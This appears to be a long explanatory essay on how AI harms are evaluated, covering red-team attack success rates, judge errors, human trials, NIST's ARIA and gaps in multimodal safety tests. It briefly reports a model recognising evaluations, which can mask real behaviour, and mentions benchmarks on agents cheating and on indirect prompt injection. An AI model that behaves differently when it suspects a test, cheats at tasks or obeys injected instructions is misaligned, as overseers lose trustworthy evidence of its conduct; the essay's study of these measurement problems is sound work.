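In adversarial testing, also called red teaming, people or automated tools search for inputs that make a system fail. They start with goals, such as getting a chatbot to help with a crime, and adapt their approach to how the system responds. The most direct result is a collection of failures, and one example is enough to prove that a failure is possible.

The cost depends on how long the search continues and how skilled the testers are. A fixed set of prompts is cheaper but can miss many weaknesses. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used a tool that adjusts its prompts after each attempt, and the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. Approaches that worked on one system were often less effective on others, so a fixed set may also underestimate the weaknesses of some systems more than others.

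MLCommons' later test compares each system's grade on ordinary hazardous prompts with its grade on adversarial ones. Of the 39 systems, 35 received a lower grade under attack, six of them by two grades, and none received a higher one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that systems with good ratings in normal use do worse under deliberate attack. The drop is clear, but its size is less certain, because MLCommons says the test's labelling errors are still too frequent for high-stakes decisions.

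Testers often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of goals that they achieved. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a difference in these rates, such as 20% for one system and 40% for another, often doesn't support the conclusion that the system with the lower rate is safer. Comparing two rates makes sense only if their estimands, the quantities they estimate, are comparable and the test measures both accurately.

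To specify the estimand, the evaluator has to define three things:

- The success criterion says which responses count as harmful for a given goal.
- The distribution of goals says what attackers want and how often they want it.
- The conditions say what attackers know, what access and resources they have, and how many attempts they get.

Poorly chosen prompts can make the results misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering only one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy. The original researchers had reported success rates of over 80% in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and taken them as a sign of weak safeguards. Comparisons between categories can also mislead, because prompts about one kind of harm may be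 easier to get answered than prompts about another.

The number of attempts can affect an attack's measured success rate more than the method does. In one published comparison, a new method had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%. For each goal, the new method could select the most promising of 392 responses, while the older one got a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

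They also tested the effect of repetition alone. They gave an older Llama model the 160 prompts unchanged, up to 50 times each, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of 17 attack methods in the original study had reached 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, and many of the prompts were harmless, so the 83% figure is weak evidence of danger. But someone who claims that a sophisticated attack works should first show that it works better than repeating the same prompt.

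If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. With a 1% chance per attempt, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This assumes every prompt has the same chance. If half the prompts have a 2% chance and the other half have none, the average for a single attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts only about 43% of the prompts will have succeeded at least once.

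| Attempts per prompt | All prompts have a 1% chance | Half have a 2% chance, half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 50% |

The average single-attempt success rate therefore isn't enough to calculate the risk from a persistent attacker. Evaluators have to repeat each prompt and report how the chance of success varies between prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 prompts under 49 system settings. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% under most of them, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose considerably under some, because fewer prompts had a near-zero chance of succeeding in a single attempt.

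Real attempts may not be independent either. Attackers learn from their failures, which raises their chances, while a company may block an account after repeated suspicious requests. Which rate to report depends on the harm. The single-attempt rate is relevant for a distressed teenager who asks a dangerous question once, while the rate over hundreds of attempts is relevant for a fraudster willing to spend all afternoon on a forged document.

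Errors in judging success can distort a comparison between two tests, even when the tests share the same goals and number of attempts. Let *a* be the true success rate, *t* the share of successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*).

Suppose two systems both have a true rate of 50%. If *t* is 76% and *f* is 16% for the first, its measured rate is 46%. If *t* is 90% and *f* is 30% for the second, its measured rate is 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time for both systems, so its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each system and each method of attack.

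Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which one judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while another put it at 64% and 36%, reversing the order. Some attacks also lead systems to make up answers that judges mistake for real help, which can make both the attack and the system look more dangerous than they are.

A low failure rate may also reflect only how a model behaves when it expects a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

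## Studies of people and society, and how to choose among methods

Studying the people who use a system, or the society around it, usually costs more and takes longer than running a benchmark. These methods vary widely in how well they can show that the AI system caused the result.

### Experiments, user research and monitoring

At the human interaction layer, Weidinger and colleagues distinguish behavioural experiments, user research and passive monitoring of use.

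In a behavioural experiment, researchers change one thing and hold the rest constant. If they decide at random who gets a chatbot, the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, so a later difference too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the chatbot caused it. But experiments are less realistic than everyday use. Participants know they are being studied, the task is often artificial, and many samples consist largely of educated people from rich countries. A small experiment can also miss a small effect, which may still matter if hundreds of millions of people use the system.

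In user research, researchers watch people use a single application, interview them, or ask them to think aloud while using it. They can also run an A/B test, which randomly shows each person one of two versions of a feature. An A/B test can establish cause, while interviews are better at revealing problems that nobody thought to test for. Researchers can also study would-be abusers in these ways and record how hard it is for them to get what they want. Findings about one application often don't apply to another. Companies have mostly used these methods to improve products, and they seldom publish the results.

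Passive monitoring uses records of what people do with a released system. It is the most realistic of these methods but the weakest at showing cause. If the heaviest users of a companion chatbot are lonely, the chatbot may have isolated them, or lonely people may have sought it out. Monitoring gives better evidence of cause when something outside the users' control changes their access, such as a long outage or a delayed launch in one country.

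### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

AI models outscore experts on several written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners do laboratory work. The study's five tasks together modelled the work of building a virus from its known genetic sequence.

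The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Neither group received a protocol or training in laboratory technique, and participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

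Before the trial began, the researchers registered its main outcome, which was completing the three central tasks. Two couriers mixed the samples from both groups before handing them over, so the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

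The interval is so wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The number of people needed in each group to detect a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is roughly

*n* = 6.2 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

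for a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had.

Other results favour AI slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. An analysis added afterwards pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

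If the comparison includes only the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference in growing cells becomes significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. But that comparison drops people after the random assignment, so if AI affected who gave up, the remaining groups are no longer alike.

A benchmark could not have predicted how the participants used the models. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the tasks, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because hand movements are easier to learn by watching.

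The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one project. AI models have also improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. The result is still good evidence that benchmark scores can overstate practical help, but it doesn't reliably show how much current models help.

### Text, voice and loneliness

Some harms appear only after weeks of use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 adults who were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also varied the topic, which could be personal, impersonal or the participant's choice, making nine groups in all.

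Questionnaires measured loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4), emotional dependence on the chatbot (from 1 to 5), time spent with other people, and "problematic" (excessive or compulsive) use. The table gives the average time people spent and the differences from text after adjusting for that time. Negative numbers are better.

| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per day | 4.35 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
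| Loneliness, compared with text | – | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence, compared with text | – | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use, compared with text | – | −0.03 | −0.04 |

The differences in loneliness are statistically significant but tiny, at about a twentieth of the standard deviation of participants' scores at the start.

These results are also less secure than those of a randomised trial usually are, because they were adjusted for how long participants talked. The researchers assigned participants to text or voice, but participants chose how long to talk, and those with voice talked for longer. Even if voice had no effect on loneliness, the adjustment could make it look protective. For example, people whose month is going badly might talk for five minutes a day in either mode, while everyone else talks for three minutes by text and five by voice. Among the five-minute users,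 the text group would then consist entirely of people having a bad month, while the voice group would be a mixture, so the voice group would appear less lonely. Adjusting for loneliness at the start, as Fang and colleagues did, would not remove this bias.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, and this finding attracted the most concern. But participants chose their own hours, so this is a correlation, and heavy use could be a result of these problems. Across all the groups, loneliness fell slightly over the month, but so did time spent with other people. No group went without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes.

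The trial can't isolate the effect of sound either, because the instructions that made the voices neutral or engaging also changed what the chatbot said. An AI classifier labeled 47% of text replies as empathetic, against 43% with the engaging voice and 29% with the neutral one. Average use was just over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, so the results may not hold for someone who talks to a chatbot all evening.

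### Pilots, impact assessments and forecasts

In a pilot or staged release, a few hospitals, schools or companies adopt the system first while researchers watch. If the researchers choose the sites at random, they can estimate what effects the system caused. They can also spend time on site. One study that did this found that an earlier, non-generative AI system amplified unfair discrimination in a police force. But effects in a pilot may disappear when everyone has the technology. For example, the first job applicants to use an AI writing assistant may get more interviews, an advantage that shrinks once every applicant has one. A pilot also exposes some people to the system before anyone knows its effects.

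An impact assessment before release works through a set of questions about who could suffer harm and how. Afterwards, assessors can track statistics, collect reports of incidents and interview the people affected. Establishing cause is difficult because so much else changes at the same time. One solution is to compare a place that gets the system early with a place that gets it late:

effect = (change in the early place) − (change in the late place)

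Suppose reported frauds per 100,000 people rise from 20 to 26 in the early place and from 20 to 24 in the late one. The estimated effect is two extra frauds per 100,000 people, assuming the numbers would otherwise have risen equally in both places.

Forecasts and simulations estimate effects in advance. For example, economists have compared what AI can do with the tasks that make up various jobs. But if they estimate that AI can do half of an accountant's tasks, they still need assumptions about employers and demand to predict whether accountants will get more done or lose their jobs.

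The laboratory trial offers a rare check on forecasts. In a companion study, experts and practised forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the three central tasks. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the forecasts were clearly too high for both groups. It is harder to tell whether the forecasters were wrong about the effect of AI, because their predictions imply that AI multiplies the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's wide uncertainty interval.

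The systemic methods illustrate what Weidinger and colleagues call Collingridge's dilemma. Evidence gathered early, while developers can still change the design easily, is less accurate than evidence gathered after release, when people have come to depend on the system and some of the damage has happened. Being able to update software after release eases the dilemma, but an update can't withdraw a faked recording from circulation. Evaluators therefore need to test at several points, starting with forecasts and small early versions of a model and continuing after release.

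### ARIA: one score from three kinds of test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried combining methods in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), reports that five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot. Each application went through model testing with scripted prompts, red teaming by people trying to break its rules, and field testing by people using it for an ordinary purpose.

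NIST (2025) used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. It told red teamers to extract the endings of television series instead of private or hazardous information. A meal planner that ignored somebody's diet represented risks of personalisation such as harmful bias, and a travel planner that invented landmarks represented confident falsehoods. An application also broke the rules if it withheld permitted information.

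Annotators labelled the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains how NIST combines the answers. NIST converts each answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk, and averages the answers to each question. It then averages the scores across questions, and finally averages the annotators' and users' scores to get one figure for each kind of test. Field testing uses medians for some of these steps. The overall score is the highest of the three figures. The table shows three examples from the pilot, with the average of the three tests added for comparison.

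| | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall score (highest of the three) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |
| Average of the three | 1.99 | 3.38 | 4.16 |

Taking the highest figure prevents good results in one test from hiding bad results in another. But it makes the overall score depend entirely on the test with the worst result, even if that test was the least reliable. The meal planner's 6.30 comes from a small sample of conversations based on a NIST script of eight prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. Even if the planner became flawless in field testing, its overall score would still be 6.30.

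The separate figures are more informative. Annotators judged the meal planner harshly in scripted conversations, while its field testers were fairly content and gave it a risk of only 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the users may have missed errors that annotators caught, that the model may perform badly on isolated scripted prompts, or that the script may not resemble real meal planning. A developer would need to read the conversations to find out which. The first explanation is the most worrying for safety, because someone with a nut allergy might be satisfied with a dangerous recipe.

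The three scores can't rank the applications. Each application did a different task, and the scores have no margins of error, even though they come from only 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions. They also measure how well an application did its job, which is not the same as measuring harm. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using the programme for oversight or certification.

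In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run their own ARIA-style evaluations. A month earlier it had released a draft of a broader framework, TEVV-Athlon, with comments due by 6 October (NIST, 2026). The framework sets out a four-stage method for designing tests around each system's risks and goals, and it covers multimodal models, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2026).

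### A procedure for choosing

Few evaluators can afford all three of ARIA's tests, let alone a trial lasting eight weeks. They can narrow the choice in five steps:

1. State the claim that the results have to support.
2. Find where that claim lies on the path from the system's output to the harm.
3. Choose the cheapest method that can observe that point.
4. Add a second method with different weaknesses.
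5. Keep the tests that guide development apart from those that provide assurance.

Choosing the claim before the method matters because people tend to start with a method they already have and then stretch the claim to fit it. A good biology benchmark can support the claim that a model answers virology questions well, but not that it helps beginners in a laboratory, which is a later point on the path to harm that a benchmark can't observe.

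Take voice-impersonation fraud as an example. A company wants to release a voice-cloning system with a safeguard meant to block copies made without the speaker's consent. The fraud follows the five steps set out earlier, from obtaining a recording to receiving the money. "The system is safe against fraud" is too vague to test, but the company and its critics might make any of the narrower claims in the table.

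| Claim | Point on the path | Cheapest suitable method | Second method | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard blocks copies made without consent | Cloning | Adversarial testing with volunteers' voices | Monitoring during a limited release | The developer, and any outsiders it admits |
| A cloned voice gets more people to pay than a stranger's voice does | Convincing | Behavioural experiment | Interviews with fraud victims | Universities, if they can use a voice system |
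| A bank's warning stops payments | Payment | A/B test of the warning | Comparison of fraud reports before and after | Banks |
| The release has not increased losses | The whole path | Impact assessment using bank and police records | Tracing reported recordings to the system | Regulators, banks and the operator |

For the second claim, the cheapest study would be to play recordings to listeners through headphones and ask which are fake. But this would measure whether people recognize fakes, and the claim is about whether they pay. A father may doubt that the caller is his daughter and pay anyway in case she is in trouble, or he may be certain that it is her and refuse because he never sends money by phone.

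An experiment can get closer by giving volunteers money to look after and later phoning to ask them to transfer it. The volunteers agree beforehand to a study that includes unexpected phone calls. Researchers randomly assign each of them to hear either the cloned voice of a relative who has consented or a stranger's voice. If the researchers expect 10% to transfer the money when they hear a stranger and want to detect a rise to 15% with the cloned voice, the earlier formula gives about 540 people per group. They would need far fewer to detect a larger effect.

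The trade-off between control and realism remains. The volunteers risk the study's money instead of their own savings, and they know they may get a strange call. Removing these protections would make the results more realistic, but it would also frighten people who had not agreed to it.

Interviews with real victims have nearly the opposite weaknesses. The victims' money and fear were real, but there is no comparison group, memories are unreliable, and people who never realised that the voice was fake can't report it. If the interviews and the experiment both indicate that a familiar voice makes people pay, that is much stronger evidence than two experiments with similar volunteers, which could both be wrong for the same reason.

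The claim about losses is the hardest to test. Releasing the system in one country first and comparing changes in fraud could underestimate the harm, because a fraudster in the first country can telephone victims in the second. Suppose the release causes four extra frauds per 100,000 people in the early country and two in the late one. The comparison gives an effect of two, which is half the true figure for the early country and leaves out the harm in the late one. The evaluator can instead compare groups of potential victims, such as customers of banks that do and don't delay unusual transfers, but that would test the delay and leave the effect of the release uncertain.

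Tracing reported recordings to the system avoids this problem because it doesn't need a comparison country. It counts only cases where the victim kept a recording and the operator can recognise its own output, so the total is a minimum.

### Who can run the study

No single organisation has everything this example needs. Universities often know most about running experiments with people, but may have neither the unreleased system nor the records of use and payments. After choosing a method, an evaluator therefore has to find out early whether the necessary partner will cooperate, and may have to make a weaker claim if it won't.

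Cooperation with industry also raises questions about independence. Four of the loneliness trial's 11 authors worked at OpenAI, whose product they were testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the laboratory trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design. Neither fact shows that the results are biased, and the loneliness trial reported unwelcome findings about heavy use. Registering the main outcome in advance and hiding group membership from assessors, as Hong and colleagues did, protects readers against bias better than a conflict-of-interest statement does.

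### Tests for development and tests for assurance

Developers need frequent tests to see whether their changes help, but using the same tests to decide whether to release a system makes it look safer than it is, even if nobody cheats.

Suppose a company makes 20 versions of its voice system, all of which wrongly clone a voice in 10% of attempts. It tests each version with 200 attempts and keeps the one with the lowest rate. The standard error of each result is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points, and the best of 20 independent results will on average be almost 1.9 standard errors below the true value. The company will see a rate of about 6% and may believe it has nearly halved the rate of wrongful cloning, but a fresh test of the chosen version would on average give 10%.

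*Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind separated development tests from assurance tests for its Gemini models. The development team could run the development tests whenever it liked to compare versions. For critical kinds of harm, the company ran "arm's-length" assurance tests before deciding on release, with prompts that the development team couldn't see.

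This guards against tuning to the prompts, but a single company still ran both kinds of test and made the decision. In their 2023 framework, Weidinger and colleagues go further and call for a meaningful separation between a system's developers and its evaluators.

In the voice example, the developers could tune the safeguard on one group of volunteers while the assurance team holds back other speakers, languages and attack methods. If the team hands over the recordings that got through, the developers can block those particular cases, and the team will need new ones before the next release. If it reports only a rate, the developers will know that the safeguard fails but not how to fix it. As a compromise, the team can describe the type of failure, such as cloning from a noisy recording, and let the developers collect their own examples.

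## How large the multimodal gap is and why it exists

After choosing a method, an evaluator still needs a test for the kind of content the system produces. In 2023 there were many safety tests for text and almost none for audio or video. More exist now, but they may not be valid, and developers may not run them.

### The counts from 2023

Weidinger and colleagues collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of on 10 October 2023, and sorted them by the type of output tested. About 75% tested text. Four tested audio, and they found none for video. Even for representation harms, which had many evaluations, 60 of the 83 covered only text.

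The next year, an overlapping team published a fuller review, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). They searched academic databases, the websites of AI policy organisations and developers' technical documents, followed citations, and invited submissions through an online form. They included publications from 1 January 2018 to 15 December 2023 that contained an evaluation and reported the results of applying it to a generative system. They found more than 200 evaluations, with the same pattern. Most assessed only text, four assessed audio output and none assessed video.

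These rules affect what the numbers mean. The review left out existing methods for detecting harm in video because nobody had applied them to a generative system. It also left out anything not published in English. Both reviews classified tests by output, so a test of a chatbot's written answer to a photograph counts as a text test. The counts also give a small experiment the same weight as a benchmark with thousands of prompts.

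Rauh and colleagues think the gap probably reflects the early spread of chatbots more than any judgement about where harm is likely. Neither a lack of systems to test nor a lack of plausible harms explains it. Convincing voice and music generators already existed in 2023, and the recordings used to train voice generators probably overrepresent some voices and dialects, which could make them work worse for everyone else. Researchers had documented this problem in speech recognition, but Rauh and colleagues found no tool for measuring it in generative systems.

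### Tests published since then

*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) still cites the collection of more than 200 evaluations as evidence that a modality gap exists. Two large reviews from 2026 don't provide newer figures. Yu and colleagues coded their 210 benchmarks for features such as severity levels and follow-up questions, but not for modality. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 benchmarks released since 2018 and has a field for each one's input modalities, but its summary statistics don't break the total down by modality.

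Solanke concludes that the main problem is fragmentation rather than scarcity, because many tests use the same name for different measurements. That is plausible for text, but a total that pools all modalities can't show whether there are enough tests for sound or video. The total also includes many unmaintained tests, since the code repositories of 137 of the 195 benchmarks have gone stale.

Individual papers show that the zero for video is out of date. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) lists three earlier benchmarks for models that receive audio or video, and adds a new one for combinations of modalities. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tests generators that produce video with sound. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) calls its evaluation of seven models comprehensive and multimodal, but it covers only text alone, text with images, and image generation, not audio or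 video.

Claims about gaps in existing tests also need checking, because researchers presenting a new test have a reason to emphasise the flaws of earlier ones. *MCBench* (2026) states that no dedicated safety benchmark exists for "omni" models, which can process images and sound together. Yet it cites Omni-SafetyBench, a safety benchmark for such models, though one that concentrates on whether they refuse openly harmful requests.

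Researchers' admissions about their own data are more convincing. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) presents a guardrail, a model that screens content for harm. The paper acknowledges that most of the examples used to train and evaluate the model contain a single modality, or text with one other modality, and that more complex combinations remain underexplored.

Even when a test exists, it may not measure much. *AssurAI* (2025), a Korean project, tested Google's video generator Veo 2 by scoring a single still frame from each clip. This method can catch a visible wound, but it misses sound and any threat that develops over several seconds. Two small OpenAI models did the scoring, and nobody calibrated their scores against human ratings. *AssurAI* describes the result as a minimal proxy, but a survey that only counts tests would still record it as a video evaluation.

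### What developers report

Developers may also skip a good test, or run it and keep the results private. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. It scored each on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 meant no mention of an evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand what the evaluators had done.

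Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this difference is probably because a developer's report scored 0 for every subject it ignored, whereas the researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations of these subjects. Still, developers' reports were often thin. Only about 8% mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, which outsiders can hardly investigate without the developer's help.

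The average score for reporting on environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Reporting on bias also declined, though less steadily, with an average of 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 in the third. A quarter's sample can be as small as one model, so the long decline in environmental reporting is better evidence than any single quarter's average.

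Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten representatives of developers. One said companies often run evaluations only if they help a product's adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Another said companies find toxic content easier to fit into their risk management than bias, because toxic content is more closely tied to their reputation. This may help explain why sensitive content was the most consistently reported subject.

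The study checked whether developers reported evaluations, not whether the evaluations were sound. Its main results are grouped by subject, developer and date, so they don't show how often developers test pictures, voices or video. But the incentives it describes apply to these media too. A company that publishes little about bias in text, where tests are cheap and plentiful, seems unlikely to publish results about bias in a voice generator.

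Customers can also consult public safety indexes, but two prominent ones from late 2026 offer little help with generated media. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on 1 December that combines five evaluations. Models score higher when they refuse harmful requests and answer similar harmless ones, in areas such as cyberattacks, self-harm, child safety and weapons. The score therefore measures whether a model refuses, not what its pictures or recordings contain. Non-consensual sexual imagery, the harm in the Grok case, is planned for a future version.

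Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Its front page names six of the benchmarks:

- two on whether safeguards withstand requests for help with chemical or biological weapons;
- one on how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks;
- one on indirect prompt injection, in which hostile instructions are hidden in material that an agent reads;
- one each on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dark patterns (manipulative design).

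The page doesn't describe any of the six as a test of images, audio or video. A model can therefore do well on both indexes even if its image or voice generator is largely untested. Developers may test these generators privately, but customers can't compare unpublished results.

### Why harms change with the modality

Modality can affect how often a violation occurs, how likely it is to cause harm and how severe that harm is, so even a good text test may not be enough to assess images, audio and video.

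A picture has to fill in details that a prompt leaves open. In a BBQ test question about which of two gym-goers is strong, the correct answer is that nobody can tell. An image generator asked to draw "the strong one" can't give that answer, because it has to draw somebody. A single picture of a man isn't evidence of bias, since a fair generator would also draw a man some of the time. The evaluator has to look at many pictures and decide which of the unrequested details to record. An evaluator who records only gender may miss that all the strong people are young and none has a disability.

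Violent, defamatory or sexual images may also do more harm than written descriptions. Rauh and colleagues suggest this because a 1976 study found that people remember images better than text. A victim of a faked sexual image has to worry both that acquaintances will believe the image and that they will remember it.

Modality can also affect whether people believe misinformation. Weidinger and colleagues cite experiments published in 2021 by Sundar and colleagues, in which people believed misinformation more readily as video than as text. Rauh and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Hameleers and colleagues as evidence that misinformation is more compelling in audiovisual form. If these results hold for AI-generated video, a video system could cause more harm than a text system with the same violation rate, because more people would act on the video.

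I wouldn't use the older results to estimate that difference today. The experiments predate systems that make convincing videos from a typed sentence, and viewers who now expect fakes may trust video less than they did. An evaluator would have to repeat the experiments with current systems and viewers.

A voice can identify a person. The sentence "I've lost my purse, can you send me some money?" is ordinary in writing or in a synthetic voice that belongs to nobody, but it can be fraud when a system imitates the voice of the listener's daughter. Because the words are the same in each case, the evaluator has to compare the sound with recordings of real people and find out whether they consented. Speech input also creates a risk, because a system that recognises speakers could reveal who is talking in a private recording.

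Harm can also come from combining parts that are harmless alone. Rauh and colleagues give the example of the caption "these smell bad", which is harmless beside a picture of a skunk but may be harassment beside a picture of a group of people. A filter that checks captions and pictures separately will miss the harassing post unless it bans the caption, which would also block the harmless post.

Adding up separate risk scores can solve the skunk case, but not others. Suppose there are two genuine flood photographs, one from Leeds and one from York, and two captions, "Flooding in Leeds" and "Flooding in York". Two of the four possible pairs are accurate and two are misleading. A filter gives each photograph and each caption a fixed score, and blocks any pair whose total exceeds a limit. The two accurate pairs contain the same four items as the two misleading ones, so their combined total is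 the same. If both misleading pairs exceed the limit, at least one accurate pair must too. To block only the misleading pairs, a filter must assess the photograph and caption together.

### How the number of cases grows

Good safety results for one combination of modalities may not carry over to another. *UniSAFE* (2026) tested systems that handle text and images on three tasks that produce text and four that produce a picture. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 8.1% of the time on average when the output was text and about 33% when it was a picture. GPT-5, since replaced by newer models, was an extreme case, but most of the systems tested were safer on average when they produced text. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the output modality may not explain the whole difference.

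Tools for checking content can have the same problem, even when they support images. *OmniGuard* (2025) reports that LLaMA-Guard-3V, a guardrail made for conversations that include images, labelled every sample safe when judging harmful images on their own.

Evaluators therefore need to treat each combination of input and output modalities as a separate case, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With *m* modalities, the input can contain any non-empty selection of them, which gives 2ᵐ − 1 possibilities. The same is true of the output, so there are (2ᵐ − 1)² combinations.

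| Modalities the system accepts and produces | Possible inputs | Possible outputs | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Text and images | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Text, images and audio | 7 | 7 | 49 |
| Text, images, audio and video | 15 | 15 | 225 |

Testing all six areas of harm at all three layers of evaluation takes 18 kinds of test for a text system and 4,050 for a system with all four modalities. Running 1,000 trials for each of the 225 combinations of input and output modalities would produce 225,000 outputs, even for one harm at the capability layer. If none of those outputs were violations, the upper bound on the violation rate for each combination would still be 0.3%.

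The formula also ignores the number of attachments and their content. It treats a request with one picture like a request with ten, although a user could spread a forbidden instruction across several pictures. The video generator MAGI-2 accepts up to ten images, five videos and five audio clips in a request, which allows 11 × 6 × 6, or 396, combinations of attachment counts, including none. Content adds further combinations, since checking 100 captions and 100 pictures separately takes 200 judgements, but checking every caption with every picture takes 10,000.

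Evaluators don't have to test all of these, because many systems accept more modalities than they produce, and some combinations are rare or add no new danger. A developer can start with the combinations that people use most and those that could do the most harm, such as a stranger's photograph with an instruction to undress the person in it. But the list needs revising whenever the system changes. Adding one modality to both the input and the output multiplies the number of combinations by more than four, and a safety report written before the change doesn't cover the new ones.

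## Reusing text tests through adaptation and transcription

Writing new tests for all 225 combinations of input and output modalities is impractical, so evaluators often start with existing text tests. They can adapt a text test, for example by reading its prompts aloud to a voice system. They can also transcribe a system's output, turning speech or pictures into words that an existing text classifier can check. Both methods are much quicker than building a test from scratch, but an evaluator who uses them carelessly can get a precise score for something other than what they meant to measure.

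### How "bias" came to mean gender and occupation

Two tests from 2018, Winogender and WinoBias, were later used for purposes far from their original one. Both were designed to check programs that do coreference resolution, which means working out whom or what a word such as "she" refers to. In the sentence "The receptionist thanked the surgeon because she had found the missing file," "she" is the surgeon, but a program that associates surgeons with men may link "she" to the receptionist. If the program gets the same sentence right with "he", a stereotype about jobs probably explains the mistake.

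For that task, gender and occupation were sensible things to test. Weidinger and colleagues describe how developers of large text generators went on to use the two tests as measures of social bias in general, and how OpenAI used the same pattern to examine images from its generator DALL-E 2. Other researchers then built image tests from scratch, and they too measured bias by comparing gender with occupation.

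Moving to pictures changed what a score means. The sentence about the missing file has a correct answer, and its pronoun indicates a gender. A picture of "a surgeon" has no correct answer, so the evaluator has to choose a standard, as with the pictures of nurses, and annotators have to guess the gender.

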